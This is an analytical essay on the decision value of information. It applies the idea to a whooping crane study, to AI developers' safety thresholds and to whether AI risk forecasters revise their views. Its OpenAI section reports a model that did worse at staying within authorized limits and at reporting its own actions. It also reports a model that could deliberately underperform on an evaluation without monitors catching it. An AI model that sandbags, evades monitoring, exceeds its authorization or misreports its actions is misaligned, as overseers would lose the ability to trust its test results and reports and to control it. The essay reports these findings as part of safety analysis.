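
Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions by how much the answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. A government or company deciding whether to adopt a safeguard needs a different ranking, because an answer helps it only by leading to a better choice. Decision value measures that benefit, and it can reverse the order of two questions. One question can be almost three times as informative as another and still have no decision value. Wildlife managers have used decision value to choose what to study. Published examples for AI safety are hard to find, but AI developers do something related when they announce which model abilities would lead them to add safeguards. In 2026, test results affected what OpenAI did with two of its models, though the company still decided much case by case.

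### Choosing before and after the answer

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave the standard definition in 1961. Take the result a decision-maker can expect if they choose after hearing the answer, and subtract the result they can expect if they choose now. For a yes-or-no question:

decision value = P(yes) × (best expected result after a yes) + P(no) × (best expected result after a no) − (best expected result now)

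The decision-maker can pick a different action after each answer, but must pick a single action now. Decision value therefore can't be negative, and it is zero if the same action is best after both answers.

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued in 1966 that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because they leave out what the outcomes would cost. The share of maximum has this limitation. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that Howard measured an answer's value as the most someone should pay for it, while Raiffa and Schlaifer used the expected gain in utility. The examples below assume a decision-maker who cares only about average costs, for whom the two measures agree.

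Suppose a harm would cost 100, in millions of dollars, and a safeguard costing 5 would prevent it completely. The risk is 20%. Going without the safeguard has an expected cost of 20, so the decision-maker should buy it, and should go without only if the risk falls below 5%. They could first investigate one of two questions:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 90% |
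| Risk after a yes | 32% | 22% |
| Risk after a no | 8% | 2% |
| Share of maximum | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Best choice after a yes | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| Best choice after a no | Safeguard | No safeguard |
| Decision value | 0 | 0.3 |

Question A would teach the decision-maker much more about the risk, but both answers leave the risk above 5%, so they would buy the safeguard either way. Question B will probably change their estimate very little, but there is a 10% chance that the answer is no and the risk falls to 2%. They could then skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 2 instead of paying 5. A 10% chance of saving 3 is worth 0.3.

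With perfect information, they would know whether the harm is coming. They would then pay 5 in the 20% of cases where it is and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. Perfect information is therefore worth 4, and they should not pay more than that for any answer. Questions A and B provide only partial information, since some risk remains after either answer.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the 20% is the chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and a dangerous model will cause the harm unless the company adds the safeguard. Suppose also that the test never flags a safe model and catches 90% of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so the company can skip the safeguard, and the test is worth 2.1. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, one that passes still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. The company should then add the safeguard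 whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. The test would have to catch about 79% of dangerous models before a pass could change the decision.

### What to study about whooping cranes

*Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) combines this calculation with a Delphi panel in a study of the whooping crane, an endangered bird with fewer than 400 left in the wild in late 2008. Since 2001, conservationists had been releasing captive-bred cranes to start a new population, which nested at the Necedah National Wildlife Refuge in Wisconsin. The birds survived well but hardly reproduced. By spring 2009, only three of 41 nests with eggs had hatched chicks, and only one had produced a fledgling. Parents seemed to be abandoning their nests, and nobody knew why.

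At a workshop in March 2009, experts listed 34 possible causes and kept the eight they thought most plausible. Each expert divided 40 points among the eight, and the researchers used the averages as probabilities. The refuge's managers drew up seven strategies. Ten experts then predicted how well each strategy would work under each cause, in two rounds at the workshop and a third by email. The researchers combined the predictions for four aims into a score from 0 to 1, giving breeding success 60% of the weight.

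| Possible cause | Probability | Best strategy if true | Its score | Score for restoring meadows | Share of the value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies harass nesting birds | 29.1% | Stop salvaging eggs | 0.589 | 0.373 | 54% |
| Too little food at the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0.992 | 0.992 | under 1% |
| Rearing by costumed humans | 11.9% | Avoid disturbance | 0.485 | 0.429 | 6% |
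| Human disturbance | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.740 | 0.363 | 32% |
| Birds still too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | 0.735 | 0.735 | under 1% |
| Too little food all year | 6.6% | Restore meadows | 0.792 | 0.792 | under 1% |
| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | 0.466 | 0.466 | under 1% |
| Biologists remove eggs too readily | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.662 | 0.436 | 8% |

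(Biologists "salvaged" eggs by taking them from nests that looked abandoned. Swapping eggs meant replacing them with eggs from captive birds that were closer to hatching.)

Without more research, the best strategy was to restore the refuge's meadows to increase the food supply. Its expected score was 0.590. If the refuge manager learned the true cause before choosing, the expected score would rise to 0.707. Perfect information would therefore improve the expected score by 0.117, or about 20%.

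The value of confirming a cause is its probability multiplied by what the manager would gain from switching strategy. For black flies, this is 29.1% × (0.589 − 0.373), or 0.063, just over half of the total. A food shortage at the refuge was the second most likely cause, but confirming it was worth almost nothing because the manager would restore the meadows anyway. Human disturbance was less than half as likely and accounted for about a third of the value. (This shortcut works because ruling out any one cause would still have left the meadows as the best choice.)

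The researchers also calculated what the manager would learn from trying each strategy. Restoring meadows was the best choice given existing knowledge but would reveal little about the cause. Killing flies would reveal the most if the manager could measure the results very precisely, capturing more than 60% of the value of perfect information. With less precise measurements, leaving the eggs alone would reveal more.

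These figures depend heavily on a few odd predictions. If flies were the cause, the experts expected the refuge to do better by leaving eggs alone than by killing flies. If they had still scored killing flies at 0.425 but rated every other strategy lower, confirming the fly hypothesis would have been worth only about 0.015, a quarter as much. If human disturbance was the cause, they scored swapping eggs at 0.740 and keeping people away at only 0.256. Runge and colleagues can't explain some of the predictions about swapping eggs, and suspect that the experts were tired or had misunderstood each other. Flies and human disturbance together account for 86% of the value of perfect information, so another round of questions about them would have been worthwhile.

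Biologists tested the fly hypothesis in the springs of 2011 and 2012 by treating two rivers near the refuge with a soil bacterium that controls insects, according to the International Crane Foundation. *Examination of multiple working hypotheses to address reproductive failure* (Barzen, Converse and colleagues, 2018) reports that suppressing the flies doubled the chance that eggs would hatch. But the extra hatching did not improve overall reproductive success, so controlling flies would not have been enough to make the population grow satisfactorily.

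The 2009 calculation could not have predicted this result because it assumed that exactly one of the eight causes was true, which ruled out a second obstacle that would remain after managers removed the first. The experiment was still useful because it kept the refuge from relying on fly control alone. The causes were uncertain enough in 2015 to prompt a new round of expert judgments and a new calculation, which *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020) describes.

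### Little comparable work on AI

The AI forecasting studies don't make this calculation. McCaslin and colleagues hoped that their interview method would help decision-makers, but they scored each question by how much its answer would change forecasts of extinction. The cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues estimate how much additional damage AI might cause, which would be one input to the calculation. Someone would also have to list the available safeguards and estimate what each would cost and how well it would work under each hypothesis about the danger.

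A critic could object that anyone who knew all this would have little left to learn. Runge and colleagues reply that people who choose a policy already rely on guesses about these things, and the calculation only requires them to write the guesses down. That is a good answer for a refuge manager with seven strategies, but it is less convincing for decisions about extinction, because the value people place on avoiding extinction can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the harm in the earlier example were valued at 1 million instead of 100, the safeguard would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.0005%, and neither question would affect the decision.

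Smaller decisions are more promising. A company deciding whether to spend another month testing a model before release knows roughly what the delay would cost and how it could respond to a bad result. Its experts could estimate the chance of each result and how much harm the company would avoid by responding to it. A rough calculation might show that the company is running several tests whose results it would never act on.

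### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers use thresholds as a simpler way to connect answers to decisions. A developer decides in advance that any model with a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards, then tests its models for that ability. Deciding early also helps the developer keep to the rule, since a bad result is easier to explain away when a finished product is waiting for release.

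Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's later rewrite, explains that the original set required safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was far enough below the next threshold, or one that had crossed it if the company had added the stronger safeguards.

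Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, distinguishes what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
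| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Meet a similar standard against well-funded teams |
| AI with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the AI's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do this |
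| AI fully automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Log and analyze all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and get outside review of risk reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the AI itself |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This concern is reasonable, but without the commitment, test results are less closely tied to decisions. A model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards would have triggered a pause under the original policy, but under the new one it might lead to a published argument for going ahead.

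### OpenAI's two Astra models

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use, isolated the model more strictly during development, and monitored everything the model did. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use.

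Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security rules on preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. An earlier security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also caused concern, although Astra played no part in it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the response was due to the threshold.

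Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had been expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explains in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within what users had authorized and the other about reporting the actions it had taken.

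OpenAI put Astra on sale, though it could break into well-protected systems, but held back GPT-6.1, which was somewhat worse at following limits. The reason may be the alternatives OpenAI had. It believed that added safeguards could control Astra's cyber abilities, and it could avoid GPT-6.1's faults by continuing to offer the older model. A small change in a test result can matter a lot to a decision if a good alternative is available.

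The rule that OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1 is less clear. Jain compared the model with an earlier one, but outsiders can't tell from that comparison how much worse a model can do before OpenAI holds it back. Someone forecasting the release in August would have had to predict the company's judgment as well as the test results.

OpenAI also found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI saw this mainly when it had instructed the model to behave this way, and it found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. But if future models hide their abilities without being told to, a safety test could end up like the one that catches only half of the dangerous models, and a pass would then be no reason to relax a safeguard.

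### A threshold that moves, and one that Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress to go twice as fast as it otherwise would, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's illustration, the resources behind a model grow by the equivalent of ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. If the company waited for a full year of evidence of the doubling, it would already have models that it had not expected for another year.

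On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document dated one day earlier, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. Both statements can be true, since the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

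Acting on an expectation gives the company more time to prepare. It also makes the decision harder to check, because outsiders can't compare a private forecast with a test score. A company could use this discretion to declare early that a threshold has been met, or to delay declaring it. Publishing the forecast, with the evidence that would change it, would make the decision easier to judge.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 of its policy does not make a pause automatic when the threshold is reached. The policy commits Anthropic to delay as necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. In other situations not covered by the policy's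 specific commitments, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The pause therefore looks more like a new judgment than the automatic result of the policy.

Anthropic had also not finished deciding how to respond to faster research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Its deadline was two months after Anthropic declared the threshold met. A threshold is much less useful if the company crosses it before deciding how to respond.

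Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI has two frameworks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the other may define catastrophic risk differently.

Some of this flexibility is reasonable. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a fixed test score could measure the wrong thing. But a forecaster who learns that "the threshold was crossed" may not know which threshold, or whether the company would have said the same under last year's wording. Whenever a company revises a threshold, it could report whether its latest models would have crossed the old one. Readers could then see whether the change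 had affected a decision.

### Disputed costs

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about which question to investigate, because decision value depends on costs. The table below repeats the earlier example, with a harm of 100 and a risk of 20%, for safeguards with different costs:

| Cost of the safeguard | Best choice now | Decision value of A | Decision value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
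| 1 | Safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Safeguard | 0 | 0.3 |
| 15 | Safeguard | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 25 | No safeguard | 3.5 | 0 |
| 40 | No safeguard | 0 | 0 |

Question A is worthless if the safeguard costs 5, but clearly the better question if it costs 15. Neither question matters if the safeguard is very cheap or very expensive, since the choice is then obvious. An organizer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to estimate the cost of a safeguard before studying the risk. For AI, costs may be as hard to agree on as risks. A six-month delay might lose a company a large share of its market, or very little if competitors also slow down.

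### When someone else makes the decision

A regulator, a company and the public can also value the same answer differently. Suppose the safeguard costs 5 again, but the company would bear only half of the harm. It would buy the safeguard at any risk above 10%, so it buys at 20%. If it then learns that the answer to question A is no, the risk is 8% and the company's expected loss is only 4, so it drops the safeguard, even though the expected harm to everyone is 8. Averaged over both answers, learning the answer makes the company better off but raises the total expected cost to society from 5 to 6.5.

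The opposite can happen too. If the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, it wouldn't buy the safeguard at 20%, and the total expected cost would be 20. A yes to question A would persuade it to buy, which would bring the average total down to 6.5. A regulator who already wanted the safeguard would learn nothing useful from the answer, but would have good reason to make sure the company learned it. Requiring the safeguard from the start would lower the total further, to 5.

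It therefore matters who will act on a result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers are already creating. Because the company's commitments depend partly on its competitors, a discovery about a competitor's progress or safeguards could change Anthropic's decision even if the company learned nothing new about its own models. The questions in the forecasting studies were mainly about what AI would do and how governments would react, so they may not have covered what developers learn about their competitors.

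### Answers that come too late

An answer has no decision value if it arrives after the choice, and even a perfect answer may not be worth waiting for, because the harm may occur first. In the original example, with a 20% risk and a safeguard costing 5, suppose a quarter of the risk falls before the answer arrives. Waiting without the safeguard then carries a 5% chance that the harm occurs first, with an expected cost of 5. There is also a 15% chance that the decision-maker learns in time that the harm is coming and buys the safeguard, which adds 0.75. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 5.75, compared with 5 for buying the safeguard now.

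The result would be different if the decision-maker could use a temporary safeguard while they waited. A company can easily reverse a decision to hold back a model for a month, but it can't reverse publishing the weights, because anyone may have copied them. A question that will take a month to answer might therefore be very valuable to a company that hasn't yet published the weights, but worthless if the company publishes them the next day.

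Nearly all the questions that Rosenberg and colleagues scored resolve by 2030, which seemed close in 2023. Developers now make release decisions every few months, so a question about 2030 is useful to them only if partial evidence arrives sooner. OpenAI's early evidence about Astra was valuable for this reason, even though it was less certain than the final test. Organizers who want to affect a particular decision should start with its date and look for the best evidence available before then.

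### Disagreements that make no difference to policy

The skeptic who wanted the same policy response whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity was right about some policies. If the harm costs 100, a safeguard that would eliminate the risk is justified under both estimates if it costs less than 1, and under neither if it costs more than 25. People with these estimates will disagree only if it costs between 1 and 25. If a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, they will disagree only if it costs between 0.1 and 2.5.

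Even a low estimate of the risk can justify a lot of spending. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and the deaths of most of humanity would surely be worse than losing one year's output. If we very conservatively value that loss at $100 trillion, a 1% risk would justify spending up to $100 billion on a measure that removed a tenth of the risk. The median skeptic's 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe would justify $12 billion. Mandatory testing and better security at AI companies could plausibly cost less than that. A worldwide pause lasting many years could easily cost far more, so the gap between 1% and 25% would matter when deciding whether to pause.

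This calculation assumes that both sides agree about how well the measure works. But people who doubt that AI is dangerous may also doubt that a proposed safeguard would help, or expect it to delay valuable medicines. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% might then disagree about a testing law, and settling that disagreement would take evidence about the law's effects, not only about the size of the risk.

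Before looking for cruxes, organizers could find out which kind of disagreement they have. They could give each participant a short list of policies and ask which they would support at their own estimate of the risk and which they would support at the other side's. If someone's choices stay the same, no forecast about AI risk will change them, and the organizers can ask about costs and effectiveness instead. If the choices differ on only one policy, such as a pause, the organizers can look for the estimate at which the person would switch and choose questions whose answers might move them across it.

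## Whether beliefs change when the answers arrive

Every score for a crux depends on people's predictions of how an answer would change their minds. Even careful and honest people could get those predictions wrong, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well anyone makes such conditional forecasts. Some of their 2023 questions now have full or partial answers, and other groups have surveyed forecasters more than once. Forecasters clearly revise the dates by which they expect powerful AI. There is much less evidence that they revise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, or do so by as much as they said they would.

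### Comparing the prediction with the change

The fairest way to judge how much someone changes their mind is against what they said beforehand. The forecaster in the first example put the risk at 10% and said she would go to 25% if an AI system evaded a serious attempt to shut it down. If that happens and she then says 12%, she has moved 2 of the 15 percentage points she predicted. Someone who had predicted 12% and says 12% has done what they said they would, even if a critic thinks the event should have alarmed them more.

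If one forecaster's estimate ends up lower than she predicted, that proves little, because other news may have lowered it, such as researchers finding a better way to control AI. Surveying more people doesn't solve this, since they all read the same news. Once the answer is known, organizers could instead ask her what she would now say if it had gone the other way. If she says 12% after a yes and would have said 4% after a no, the answer makes a difference of eight percentage points. She had predicted a difference of 20, with 25% after a yes and 5% after a no.

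Making this comparison for the 2023 study would require a second survey of its 22 participants. The study's report came out in 2024, years before most of the questions resolve, but it includes early evidence that participants may have underestimated how much policy would change their views. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected policy to make little difference. Their risk estimate would be 20% if the US government were carrying out at least four of Muehlhauser's proposals and about 23% if it weren't. It would be 21% with or without a law requiring tests of AI systems. Yet the three concerned participants who cited policy responses during the project lowered their estimates from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%.

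The predictions and the changes may be less inconsistent than they seem to Rosenberg and colleagues. In the hour-long version of the policy question, the concerned group's medians were 18% after a yes and 28% after a no, so participants who thought for longer did expect policy to matter. The person who went from 21% to 18% had left regulation out of their original model and added it after thinking more deeply, a change that could not have been predicted from answers to any question about future events.

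Each side can also predict how much the other will learn. When the researchers recalculated the concerned group's scores using the skeptics' probabilities, the question of whether AI would forecast better than a team of superforecasters rose from 19th place to seventh. They suggest that a large difference in rank gives one side an opportunity to bet that the other will be "more (or less) surprised than you think". Such a bet would be awkward to settle because the person whose estimate decides it could refuse to change that estimate.

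### Where three of the 2023 questions stand

The table shows what each group predicted for three questions with 2030 deadlines, using group medians.

| | AI solves a famous mathematics problem | Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | Median superforecaster says 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes: concerned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of a yes: skeptics | 20% | 3% | 5% |
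| Concerned risk estimate after a yes | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Concerned risk estimate after a no | 24% | 32% | 17% |
| Skeptic risk estimate after a yes | 0.12% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Skeptic risk estimate after a no | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Position in December 2026 | Almost certainly yes | Open, probably no | Waits for a survey in 2030 |

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. An AI system would count as responsible for solving one if researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that "key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system".

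On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step was valid. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*) and is also on Hilbert's list.

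A strict panel might question how much of the credit belongs to Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the rule allows a human to write the prompts. In September, OpenAI had also released a solution, found by its AI agents, to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

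Both groups had thought a yes was unlikely. Spread evenly over the period up to 2030, their chances of 10% and 20% come to only about 5% and 11% by November 2026. Yet neither group expected the answer to change its beliefs much. A concerned participant who is no more worried now than in October matches the group's median prediction, and so does a skeptic whose estimate has risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

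The prediction may have been poor. Participants spent about ten minutes on it, and some may have pictured a single success in 2029. On a yes-or-no question, that counts the same as two successes within three months, three years before the deadline. Asking for a third estimate, conditional on an early yes, would have captured some of the difference.

The question about alignment researchers resolves yes if at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say that their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 has halved. In November 2026, Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He put the chance of a takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% within three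 years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*, 2026).

Soares co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It says that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

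Neither statement settles the question. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" and people can't stop them. Many people might die, but under the study's rules a takeover would count as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed almost completely. Soares's statement applies only if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods. The question also includes no record of what any of the five believed in 2023, so the organizers will have to rely on the researchers' own accounts of how much their estimates have changed. Still, neither man sounds as if he has halved his estimate. If neither does, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to halve theirs.

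The concerned participants should already be reacting to this. If we treat their medians as one person's forecasts, a 20% chance of a yes gives an overall estimate of about 27%. If that chance has now fallen to 5%, the estimate should rise to about 31%, four years before anyone resolves the question.

The question about superforecasters can't be resolved until the 2030 survey, and its wording should be clarified before then. Appendix 1 of the study refers to "AI X-risk", while the main text refers to extinction. A 5% threshold is about 13 times the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate for extinction (0.38%), but only a little more than twice the estimate for a catastrophe (2.13%). "AI X-risk" probably means extinction, since the appendix cites the 0.38% figure.

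This question will also test the forecasts that the researchers calculated rather than collected. By their calculation, if superforecasters still give about 0.4% in 2030, the median skeptic should drop from 0.1% to 0.02%. A fivefold drop would be an odd response to learning that one's peers haven't changed their minds. A skeptic who stays at 0.1% may simply never have held the view that the researchers calculated for them.

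### The tournament's record on AI

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
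|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad, superforecasters had expected the first gold in 2035 and experts in 2030.

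The experts did better on all four, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the full set of questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and clean energy. On those subjects, both groups sometimes overestimated progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

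Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The skeptics' habit of assuming that the world changes slowly would therefore have helped them on most of the 38 questions but hurt them on the ones about AI.

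How much these results should change a reader's estimate of the risk depends on how independent they are. A reader who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have averaged their estimates of extinction, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, to get 1.7%. Multiplying the chances in each column of the table shows that the experts' forecasts made the four AI results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If the results were independent, the reader should now trust the experts almost completely and raise the estimate to about 3%. But all four came from the same rapid progress in language models. If they count as only one piece of evidence of average strength, the ratio is about 3 to 1, and the reader should raise the estimate only to 2.3%.

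Even that assumes that people who forecast AI progress well also judge its dangers well, and the tournament gives little reason to believe they do. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of several long-term risks. The accuracy scores cover every subject, so there could still be a link between accuracy on AI and views about AI. But these results don't show that either side should trust the other's judgment.

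These results also concern what people believed in 2022, so they can't show whether a superforecaster who gave the Olympiad gold a 2% chance became more worried when it happened. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### People who forecast repeatedly

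*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a better way to track changes in belief, a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. In the eighth wave, the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking panelists how much AI will affect human society by 2040. They had first answered it in the summer of 2025.

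In the same wave, experts and superforecasters estimated when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Superforecasters had predicted a later date than experts for an Olympiad gold. They no longer seem to expect slower progress in general, although the two comparisons involve different people and questions.

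LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's solution came a year later. The institute could ask the same people what they now conclude about AI's wider effects. But unless it also asked them in 2025 how a solution would change their views, it could not compare any change with what they had predicted.

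Panels need clearly worded questions as much as debates do. One early question had panelists predict what other panelists would later say. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how the institute presented the answers, and the institute revised its report. Anyone comparing two survey waves has to know whether a number is a panelist's own belief or a guess about what other panelists believe.

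The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts more often and explains why. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. By the start of 2026, the group's members expected slower progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. AI reaches that milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

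*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo moved that date to mid-2028 in April 2026. He did so partly because of new data. METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. He also changed his mind about what the data meant. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It is much harder for a forecaster to say in advance how such an impression would change a date than how a faster trend would.

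In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also added new methods, including one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. At that point, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in their old scenario. They called this "very unexpected". On November 10 they all forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

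Three revisions toward earlier dates in one year are only weak evidence that the group keeps reacting too little. A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. The group had also moved toward later dates before that. The revisions are good evidence that informed people change their forecasts when a measurement surprises them. But METR's estimate is so uncertain that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, so the group may have to revise again.

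### Earlier dates and higher risk

Expecting AI to arrive sooner does not necessarily mean expecting it to be more dangerous. Further confirmation that powerful AI is coming would give neither group in the 2023 study much reason to change its risk estimate, because both already expected it by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. If all the risk came from such AI and everyone became certain it would arrive this century, the concerned group's median risk estimate should rise from 20% to about 23%, and the skeptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%.

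Earlier dates can still raise the risk in two ways. They leave less time to learn to control AI, which matters most to people who think control is the hard part. They also leave more of the century for slower kinds of trouble, which matters most to the skeptics. One skeptic, James, said his view would be substantially different if the question were about later centuries. He thought very capable AI, once built, would need time to become misaligned, and then "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans".

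The survey on the next thousand years shows how large this second effect could be. For the wider set of bad outcomes, the skeptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the following century. If they came to expect everything 50 years sooner, roughly half of that 12% would move into this century, nearly doubling their estimate to about 14%. The concerned group gave only 3% to the following century, so the same shift would raise their 35% estimate for this century by less than two points. News about timelines should therefore change the skeptics' estimates more, at least for these outcomes. A survey that asked only for new dates would not measure this difference.

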